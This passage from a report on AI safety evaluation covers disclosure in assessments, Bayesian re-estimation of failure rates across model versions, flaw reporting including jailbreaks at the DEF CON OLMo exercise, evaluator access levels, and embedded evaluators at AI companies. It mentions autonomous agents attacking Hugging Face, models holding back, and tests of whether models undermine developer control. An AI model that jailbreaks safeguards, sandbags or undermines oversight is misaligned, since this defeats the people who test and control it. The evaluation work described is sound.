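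An evaluation authority can combine the formats, provided that it starts with the description and derives the rest from it. If the pharmacy chatbot's report gives a failure rate for each subject, anyone can rank the chatbot against its rivals, and a pharmacists' association could set its own pass mark for children's doses. The association would then have to defend that pass mark, which is reasonable because it knows more than the evaluator about what pharmacists can tolerate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes risk scores for AI models, similarly suggests that developers check a model's scorecard against their own thresholds.

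In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons advises readers not to rely on its grades alone and to carry out their own checks, including assessments by qualified third parties.

### What an assessment has to state

A buyer may consult an assessment years after its publication, when the people who wrote it have moved on and the product has changed many times. Here is what one might contain for an imaginary pharmacy chatbot:

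| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Chatbot version 4.2, with the underlying model's permanent identifier |
| Configuration | Pharmacy's own instructions and dose filter switched on, web search off |
| Date | 2 to 6 November 2026 |
| Test version | Children's medicines test, third edition, 250 questions |
| Access granted | Ordinary customer account, no logs, no view of the model's internals |
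| Result and uncertainty | 15 wrong answers, or 6%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 9.7% |
| Severity | Marginal to Catastrophic on MIL-STD-882E, depending on the medicine |
| Conflicts of interest | Pharmacy paid a fixed fee in advance, one evaluator used to work there |
| Known gaps | English only, single questions, no uploaded prescriptions |

Leaving out the configuration could do the most damage. AISI's results on the Zero Energy range would seem to describe public products if AISI hadn't explained that it had switched off the models' safeguards. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* advises evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. An evaluation authority can keep such a record without publishing the secret prompts by numbering each edition of the test and storing its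 full text.

Without a list of the known gaps in an assessment, readers may take a missing result as good news. A parent who asks in Somali, for example, might assume that the 6 percent applies to them.

Staufer and colleagues proposed a standard format for this kind of information, called an audit card. It covers who the evaluators were, how they were chosen and paid, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. An authority could add these entries to its ordinary report instead of writing a separate document.

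Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to early 2025 to see how much of this evaluators already disclosed. They scored each item 0, 1 or 2 for how fully the report covered it, regardless of the quality of the evaluation. A report could get full marks on the review item by stating that no review had taken place and explaining why.

The reports averaged 1.25 points for explaining what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for specifying access and resources, which 7 of the 20 did. Only 3 gave any details of how the organisation had selected evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

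Thirteen of the 20 documents came from developers, whose conflict of interest is obvious. The other seven came from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and government institutes), and all scored zero on selection and payment. Readers of those reports had to find out elsewhere whether the evaluator depended on the developer's goodwill. One interviewee attributed such omissions to lack of time and to a belief that the technical details are enough to show a report's quality.

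Staufer and colleagues checked 21 governance documents, including rules and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosure about selection and payment, and only two did so for access and resources.

Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reports take time, which small evaluators often lack, and that readers can't easily verify what a report discloses. They suggest blacking out confidential details where necessary. An evaluation authority should have less extra work than a one-off auditor, because its funding, terms of access and the gaps in its test will often stay the same from one version of a chatbot to the next.

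## Revising estimates as systems, evidence and the world change

An evaluation report should state what would make its findings obsolete. None of the 20 reports in Staufer and colleagues' survey did. Findings can become obsolete because the evaluator learns more about the same system, the developer changes the system, or people use or attack it in new ways. Some of these changes call for a new calculation, and others for a new test.

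| What changed | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The evaluator runs another 2,000 trials on the same version | Update the figure |
| System | A pharmacy replaces the model behind its chatbot | Run the existing test on the new version |
| Mix of questions | Parents ask about children's medicines more often | Recalculate with new weights |
| Correct answers | Doctors lower a recommended dose | Mark the stored answers again |
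| Kind of use | Customers start uploading photos of prescriptions | Write a new test |
| Attackers | Someone finds a wording that gets past the dose filter | Write a new test |

When the mix of questions people ask a system changes, an evaluator can recalculate its overall failure rate and publish the new figure without testing the system again. The pharmacy chatbot in the earlier example got 6 percent of questions about children's doses wrong. Those questions made up 1 percent of real use, so they added 0.06 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If a winter outbreak tripled their share, they would add 0.18 points.

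Telling new evidence from a changed system is harder. Suppose a parent reports a dangerous answer from a chatbot a week after an update. The update may have caused it, or the chatbot may have been giving that answer for a year. An evaluator that has kept the old version can put the question to both versions many times. If only the new version fails, the old assessment stands, but if both fail, the old assessment was too favourable and needs correcting. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends tracking safety properties through successive updates, which can also reveal failures that return after a repair.

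### Combining old and new results

Suppose an evaluator asks the chatbot 2,000 questions about children's medicines, and 4 of its answers would put a child in hospital. The simplest estimate of the failure rate is 4 in 2,000, or 0.2 percent. A Bayesian estimate also uses a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the test.

For pass-or-fail results, the prior is often a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has the same effect on the estimate as a earlier failures and b earlier successes. An evaluator who knows little in advance might choose Beta(0.5, 0.5), which counts as half a failure and half a success. Adding the test results gives Beta(4.5, 1996.5), and the estimate is its mean:

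4.5 / (4.5 + 1996.5) ≈ 0.22%

On these assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate lies between about 0.07 and 0.47 percent.

More evidence about the same version adds to the counts. If another 2,000 trials produced 2 failures, the estimate would fall to 6.5/4,001, or 0.16 percent. If doctors lowered a recommended dose, and re-marking the original answers revealed 3 additional dangerous ones, the original estimate would instead rise to 7.5/2,001, or 0.37 percent.

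A new version is harder to assess. Suppose the pharmacy releases one before either of those things happens, and the new version gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 trials. The evaluator has to decide how much the old version's 4 failures should count in the new version's estimate.

One method is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000 for using old data in a new study. It multiplies the old results by a weight, w, between 0 and 1. *A basket trial design based on power priors* (2023) sets out the version for yes-or-no data. With the prior used here, the estimate is:

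estimated rate = (0.5 + w × r₀ + r) / (1 + w × n₀ + n)

The old version had r₀ failures in n₀ trials, and the new one had r failures in n trials.

| Weight on old data | Calculation | Estimated rate | Upper end of 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full use) | 4.5 / 3,001 | 0.15% | 0.32% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 / 1,501 | 0.10% | 0.31% |
| 0 (no use) | 0.5 / 1,001 | 0.05% | 0.25% |

Depending on the weight, the same test results support estimates that differ by a factor of three. The upper ends are closer together, but the choice of weight could still determine whether the chatbot passes. If a pharmacists' association required the upper end to be below 0.3 percent, the new version would pass with a weight of 0 but fail with a weight of 0.25.

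The pharmacy would therefore want a weight of 0 after a good result and a weight of 1 after a bad one. If the new version had failed 9 times in 1,000 trials, the estimate would be 0.95 percent without the old data and 0.45 percent with all of it. The evaluator should choose the weight before running the new test, publish the reasons for it, and also show the results for weights of 0 and 1.

### How much the old version should count

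The weight is a judgment about how similar the two versions are. If the pharmacy has only changed the chatbot's greeting, a weight near 1 is reasonable. If it has replaced the underlying model, the old failures may be very weak evidence about the new version.

The new results often can't show whether the update made the chatbot safer. If the new version still had a failure rate of 0.2 percent, it would have a 14 percent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, so a clean result is weak evidence of improvement.

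Statisticians can also let the data help set the weight given to old data, which *From priors to performance* (2026) calls dynamic borrowing. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that, in typical cases, this method can ignore old data that conflict with the new data, but never gives old data full weight, however well the two agree. This discounting is fairly safe if the old version of a system was better than the new one, but it discards useful evidence if the two versions are nearly identical.

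Drug regulators face a similar choice when they combine trials. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections. The main analysis of its final-stage trial formally included data from an earlier trial. In two other cases, reviewers accepted the use of adults' results to assess diabetes drugs for children. They had concluded that the disease works similarly in both groups, although it progresses differently.

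The drug stayed the same in each of those cases, but AI developers change their products. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke the rules less often in five families and more often in four. The rate rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, more than chance could easily explain. An evaluator who gave the older models' results full weight when estimating the newer models' rates would have understated both increases.

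Even certainty that a new version is better than the old one doesn't justify reusing the old version's prior to assess it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that doing so can make the new version look safer than it is.

A small example shows how this surprising result arises. Suppose the evaluator thinks the old chatbot's failure rate is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 100. The new chatbot is certainly no worse, but if the old rate was 1 in 100, the developer's repair may have cut it only to 1 in 1,000. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would almost never get through 1,000 trials without a failure, while one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would do so 37 percent of the time. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is therefore about 1 in 2.3 million under the old prior, but about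 1 in 3,700 under a prior that allows for the partial repair.

Littlewood and colleagues also calculated how bad a new system could be if the evaluator knew the old failure rate and was only fairly confident of an improvement. With an old rate of 0.2 percent and 95 percent confidence, the expected failure rate before testing could be as high as 5.2 percent, because the remaining 5 percent of probability allows for a system that always fails. A few hundred good answers would rule out that extreme case, but the result is a useful warning against skipping a test because an update is "probably fine".

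*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that its method also applies to an unchanged system in a new setting. For example, a pharmacy chatbot that moves into a hospital is the same software, but nurses will ask it different questions.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues that old data are often a poor starting point because the system, its use and its environment have all changed. It recommends asking experts how much they expect the changes to affect reliability. Experts could estimate this for a new dose filter, whose purpose is clear, but would find it much harder for a newly trained language model. After a change of model, the main published figure should therefore give the old version's data a weight of 0, and the old version's result should appear beside it.

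### Learning from incidents and flaw reports

Reports of harm after a system's release are also evidence, but they don't fit into the Bayesian formula. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite the Stanford AI Index's counts of 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They call such figures "severe underestimates" because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious cases.

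The increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to each user. If the number of users had tripled over those two years, incidents per user would have fallen. Reporting is also selective. Journalists write about famous products and dramatic harm, and a parent who never connects a child's illness with a chatbot's advice won't report it. Even the number of reports per user would therefore depend heavily on publicity.

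Reports are still the best way to learn about hazards that nobody thought to test for. They can also change a severity rating if the harm turns out to be worse than the evaluator expected.

Williams and Scurrell consider drug-safety surveillance the closest parallel to monitoring AI's slower harms. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects and look for combinations of drug and side effect that appear unusually often. Suppose 12 percent of complaints about one pharmacy chatbot concern children's doses, compared with 3 percent for its rivals. The ratio of 4 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot fails. The chatbot may attract few complaints about anything else, or a newspaper story may have prompted parents to write in.

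Estimating the rate takes a separate study with a known denominator. By July 1999, US health authorities had received 15 reports of bowel obstruction in babies given RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. They recommended suspending its use, and researchers then compared affected babies with healthy ones. The added risk was roughly 1 in 10,000, which nobody could have calculated from the 15 reports alone. An evaluation authority can estimate a rate faster, because it can put thousands of new questions to a chatbot without endangering anyone.

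### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas tested how well flaw reports work for language models, using OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). A panel from the institute and UL Research Institutes judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

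To win a prize, a participant had to show that OLMo did not behave as documented. Reviewers rejected most reports at the first stage, usually because the report gave a single example of a known kind of failure. In ordinary software security, one working attack proves that a weakness exists, but a language model makes occasional mistakes anyway, so one bad answer may show only that somebody tried often enough.

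*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter to explain which reports are worth acting on. Everyone expects the filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth acting on.

The panel changed its rules during the first day to offer $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then produced so many jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards by disguising what the user wants) that the panel stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated at first because the panel rejected his single prompts. The $50 prizes helped, but the jailbreak rule frustrated him again. After several talks with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he left with $2,350.

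A policy researcher noticed that OLMo's documentation seemed to support using the model for legal advice. The model readily gave legal advice, and parts of it were wrong or invented. The panel responded by adding a statement that OLMo was not for legal use. The statement may deter careful users, but it wouldn't have changed the model's answers, so an evaluator should not lower the estimated prevalence of flawed legal advice because of it.

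The reports also led the panel to discover a fault in the set-up. When OLMo's safety filter, WildGuard, detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and the participants could not see that it was happening.

The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could exaggerate OLMo's failure rate by leaving out its good answers. But the record couldn't show how often OLMo fails in ordinary use, because most of the reports came from people trying to break its safeguards.

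In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. This would help a developer tell a systematic flaw from an isolated mistake. An evaluation authority should still remeasure the rate with its own prompts, because the person reporting the flaw chose which prompts were relevant.

### One report for many recipients

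A flaw in one model often exists in others, but people usually have to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

Most of the forms had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or how the user had accessed it. Claude, for example, comes in many versions and is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products. Without those details, an evaluator can't tell which published assessment a report contradicts, or whether an update has already fixed the flaw.

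Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has up to 30 questions, depending on the case, and six are mandatory. It produces one machine-readable file, and the person reporting can choose which developers, security bodies and databases receive it.

FLARE-AI is still mainly a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, announced its release in July 2026 and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations. If it delivers to more, an evaluation authority could receive the same report as the developer and start writing a test at once. Wider delivery would also produce more duplicate reports, and an authority that counted each duplicate as a separate failure would make its records less accurate.

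### Deciding when to test again

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose three kinds of trigger for AI models that companies run online:

- A capability trigger applies when benchmark scores or refusals shift beyond a set limit, or a dangerous new ability appears. The developer has to re-evaluate the model in full.
- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount. The developer has to update its documentation.
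- A component trigger applies when the developer changes the instructions, filters, tools or other software around the model. The developer has to disclose the change within a fixed time.

Disclosure alone would be too weak a response when an AI system gains a new tool. For example, a pharmacy chatbot that can now reorder prescriptions could do harm that no earlier test covered. A serious incident should also trigger a review, even if the system hasn't changed.

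Reassessing a system when its capabilities change also depends on someone noticing the change in time. Stelling and colleagues criticise a developer's promise to reassess later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities", because by the time someone notices a jump in ability, it may already be too large for the existing precautions. They recommend testing at frequent, regular intervals instead.

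Outsiders may not know that a system has changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models online and found none that let an outsider verify that the model in use was the one described in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. The survey relied on one person's scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. It covers only what companies make public.

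An evaluator can look for hidden changes by repeating a fixed set of questions. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests for which two versions choose different kinds of response, such as answering or refusing. If the set has 1,000 questions and a chatbot now refers users to a pharmacist on 30 that it used to answer, the drift is 3 percent. That may be an improvement, so somebody has to read the 30 answers. The measure would miss a chatbot that still answered every question but now gave the wrong dose. Because a chatbot's responses vary from one run to the next, the evaluator also needs to know how much drift appears when the chatbot hasn't changed.

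### Expiry dates

A fixed expiry date protects readers from outdated assessments when every trigger for revision fails. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that each piece of evidence carry a review date, an optional date after which nobody may rely on it, and a list of the components it depends on.

How an update affects a test result depends on the size of the change and how much the result relies on the changed part. If a result depends critically on the model, a person has to review the result after a patch, the test has to be repeated after a minor update, and a major update makes the result invalid. A result that depends little on the model stays valid without review unless the update is major. A pharmacy that replaced its model would therefore have to repeat the test of children's doses, but not a test of whether its servers kept customers' records apart.

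Srivastava suggests that approval to use the riskiest systems should last at most 90 days, and approval for the others 180 or 365. He calls these figures illustrative, and nobody has tested whether the scheme improves decisions. If a new model came out every two months, its release would usually trigger a reassessment before the 90 days ran out. The limit matters most for undisclosed changes and for long series of small patches that may add up to a different system. Srivastava's rules don't model that build-up, and he advises organisations to set their own limit.

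### Testing again and again

Every extra test is another chance for an unsafe system to pass by luck. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives a formula for this risk in AI systems that analyse data and keep updating themselves. If each bad version has a probability η of passing, the chance that at least one of G bad versions passes is:

1 − (1 − η)^G

If each bad version has a 5 percent chance of passing and there are six in a year, the chance that at least one will pass is about 26 percent. After 20 bad versions, it is 64 percent.

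The evaluator can keep the total below 5 percent, however many versions follow, by making the test stricter each time. For example, it can allow version k an error probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which gives 2.5 percent for the first version, 0.83 percent for the second and 0.42 percent for the third.

This protection requires more trials as versions accumulate. To show that a failure rate is below 0.5 percent with an ordinary error probability of 5 percent, an evaluator needs about 600 trials without a failure. Under the stricter rule, the sixth version would need about 1,340. An authority might reasonably renew each developer's 5 percent error allowance every year, as long as it publishes the rule and readers know that the 5 percent applies to one year.

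Repeatedly checking an unfinished test causes a similar problem. An evaluator who checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5 percent threshold each time, will find one by chance about 14 percent of the time. The evaluator should decide in advance when to check and use stricter thresholds at each point.

### Corrections and withdrawals

When a new version of a system comes out, the old assessment is still true of the old version, and the authority only needs to mark it as superseded. If the evaluator's answer key contained an error, such as a wrong dose, the authority should correct the resulting figure and say how much it changed. If the developer had seen the questions before the test, recalculating the result cannot fix it, and the authority should withdraw it.

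Under Srivastava's rules, a claim whose evidence becomes invalid goes back to "Unresolved". This is a sensible label for a withdrawn assessment, because the withdrawal shows only that nobody has good evidence about whether the system is dangerous.

The authority should keep the old page in place, add the date and reason for the change at the top, and notify buyers who have asked for updates. Without that page, a hospital could not find out why it had chosen a particular chatbot. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends dating the evidence for a system's safety and linking it to earlier versions.

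### A dashboard for the EU Code of Practice

Some organisations already rerun their tests. AISI has tested successive models on its cyber ranges, and MLCommons is building a system to keep AILuminate's prompts current. Emmerson and colleagues have made an open dashboard, the Systemic Risk Index, for the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

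The dashboard draws on 19 public benchmarks and grades models from F− to A+. Only the reworded questions and invented work scenarios count towards the grade, to limit contamination. Anyone can run the same tests on a new model because the code and data are public. However, the published results for 18 models don't yet show how any model's grade has changed over time.

A grade could also change while a model's behaviour stayed the same. Users can choose how much a model's general ability counts against it:

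score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a capability score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and w is the weight the user chooses. Suppose a new version of a model keeps the old version's safety score of 70, but its capability score rises from 50 to 65. With w at 0.5, its overall score falls from about 59 to 49. A good argument for lowering the score is that a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. But a reader who saw only the lower overall score might think the model had started misbehaving more often.

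In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. An authority that revises its grades should therefore say in one sentence whether the model, the test or the formula has changed.

### What can last when models don't

Many models now last only a few months, which raises the question of whether findings about them should be kept for years. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a result for one version doesn't apply to a later one just because the product has kept its name. That is correct, so the 0.22 percent figure in the pharmacy example is not a permanent fact about the chatbot.

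A test result that soon goes out of date can still be useful if it arrives quickly. If models change every two months and a ready-made test takes a week, buyers will have a current result for most of the time between changes.

Old versions also stay in use after their developers retire them. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. People can keep a downloaded model as long as they like, and its old assessment will remain accurate if they use it the same way.

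The test may stay useful longer than any result. Parents will probably ask roughly the same questions about children's medicines in five years, and the authority can replace individual questions when they stop being useful. Tests of dangerous abilities don't last as long, as AISI found when two models beat its Zero Energy range on its first use.

The record of known hazards should last longest. If one chatbot has confused adult and child doses, evaluators have a reason to check its successors and rivals for the same error, whatever model they run on.

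A series of assessments can also show how often updates make a system less safe, which no single assessment can. Suppose an authority tests a chatbot after each of 12 updates and finds that 3 made it clearly less safe. A hospital using the chatbot could then expect roughly a quarter of updates to make it worse, and might decide to delay each one until the new results came out. The estimate would be rough, with a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 53 percent, and the updates would not be fully independent. If the developer then rebuilt the chatbot around another company's model, the authority would have little reason to expect the old pattern to continue.

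## What evaluators need to see, and on what terms

To test a chatbot after each of 12 updates, an authority needs access to it 12 times. What it can conclude each time depends on how much the company lets it see. For the pharmacy chatbot, the options are roughly these:

| Access | What an evaluator could find out | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How often the chatbot gives a wrong dose | What the model would do if its filter failed |
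| Model without filters | How many wrong doses the filter catches | Why the model gets them wrong |
| Model internals | Signs that the model is holding back | What customers actually ask |
| Usage and incident records | How often real customers got a wrong dose, and how the company responded | Harm that nobody recorded |
| Staff and internal documents | Whether the company followed its own rules before release | Anything that staff conceal |

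### From the public product to the model's internals

Anyone can open an account and test the public product, with the same filters and instructions that customers get. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that those filters can hide what the model is capable of, and that usage limits can make a sample too small. If the pharmacy allowed 50 questions a day, an evaluator would need 60 days to ask the 3,000 that could rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, and the pharmacy might replace the model in that time.

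Charnock and colleagues call access "black-box" when an evaluator can send questions and read answers but can't see inside the model. A developer can make this access more informative by switching off the filters or supplying a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. If that version gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent and the public one refuses, the evaluator knows that public safety depends on the refusals. Some developers also reveal the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can help evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is holding back.

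"Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. An evaluator can then see a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous word directly, instead of asking the same question tens of thousands of times. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine all of the internals and retrain the model, for example to see how easily someone could remove its refusals.

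The taxonomy separates information and time from access to the model. An evaluator who knows which tests the company has already run can look for what they didn't cover, and one with enough time can fix a faulty test and run it again. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days.

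Charnock and colleagues define three levels of model access and information. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, suits a model that is much more capable than the last one. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for cases such as a release that depends on the result. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining the term, and Charnock and colleagues interpret the three standards it mentions as matching their levels.

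An authority that compares pharmacy chatbots could do most of its work at AL1. It would need the deeper levels mainly to test for dangerous abilities or deception.

Documents can show whether a company has good reasons for its safety claims, which testing the model can't. In May 2026, with access to unpublished material from Anthropic, METR reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR found that a survey cited in the argument had too small a sample and too few response options to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests. An evaluator with access only to the model might have reached the same conclusion without learning how weak the company's evidence for it was.

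### Testing what customers actually use

An accurate result about one part of a product can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor might test the pharmacy's website and miss a phone app that runs on a cheaper model. The pharmacy might send some customers' questions to a different model at busy times. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might carry them out when other software breaks them into small steps. And if a thief copied the model from a badly protected server, the website's filters would not apply to the copy.

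An assessment therefore has to cover the model together with its filters, instructions, tools and sources of information, and the evaluator has to check that customers get the same combination. For their second level of audit, Brundage and colleagues suggest using a statistical "signature" to compare the audited model with the deployed one.

A simple signature could be how often an answer starts with a particular word. Suppose the audited copy starts its answer to a certain question with "Never" in 280 of 400 trials, and the public chatbot does so in 220. If the two were identical, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 100,000 comparisons. The evaluator would know that something had changed, though the change might be in the instructions rather than the model. The evaluator should send such questions from ordinary customer accounts, because a company could direct a known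 evaluator's account to the approved version.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also have their own scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence readers can place in an audit of a leading AI company.

| Level | Time | Access | What readers can rely on | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, filters on or off, a little internal information | The auditor found no glaring problems, but mostly took the company's word | Now |
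| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals, safety documents, incident history, staff interviews | The company did what it said in the areas the auditor sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment would come to light | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Even a determined attempt to deceive would probably fail | Possibly late 2027 |

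These dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the last two assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that audits at the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

The paper called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices", because most evaluators then had no more access than an ordinary user. It counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach AAL-1. Three of the paper's authors worked at METR. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

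The AALs and Charnock and colleagues' access levels have similar names but define "black-box" access differently. Brundage and colleagues count the model's raw scores for possible next words as black-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues class word probabilities as grey-box. An assessment should therefore list what the evaluator could use, even if it also gives a level.

### The turn to embedded evaluators

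In 2026, autonomous AI systems at OpenAI attacked the model repository Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wanted evaluators to work inside the companies, where they could examine models during training and internal use.

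By then the companies had accepted the idea, at least in public. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic made a similar commitment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

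On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought such a promise should mean. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company and have full editorial control. They should accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should take in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
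- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact a report only for a limited time, to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
- The company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding should be secure enough to survive a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

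Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

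Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can remove from a report even without a veto. The report examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, which sounds much broader than narrow, predefined categories.

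METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. But they have to trust METR's judgment for much of the argument, which is a lot to ask because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Critics told NPR that the access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

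Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is unusually frank about the terms of its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and transcripts from earlier training. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the lab may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

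Transluce accepted weaker terms than its chief executive had called for two months earlier, when he signed the September letter in a personal capacity. That may have been sensible, since the alternative was probably no access at all. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an unusual restriction that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Employees can therefore show the team where to look, but OpenAI has some control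 over whether the public hears what they said.

The four assessors also have different jobs. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire examines models' internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire's findings may well make the models safer, but anyone buying the models should give them less weight as independent evidence.

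These arrangements are hard to place on the AAL scale. Office space, internal records and conversations with staff are typical of AAL-2 or above, but the six-week length fits AAL-1, and Transluce will see only part of what OpenAI does.

### Permission to test and to publish

Most evaluators will never work inside an AI company, so they have to open an account like anyone else. The terms of service usually forbid users from trying to get round safeguards or obtain dangerous material, which safety testers often need to do. A company that enforces its terms can close a tester's account halfway through a test, and the tester may also fear a lawsuit.

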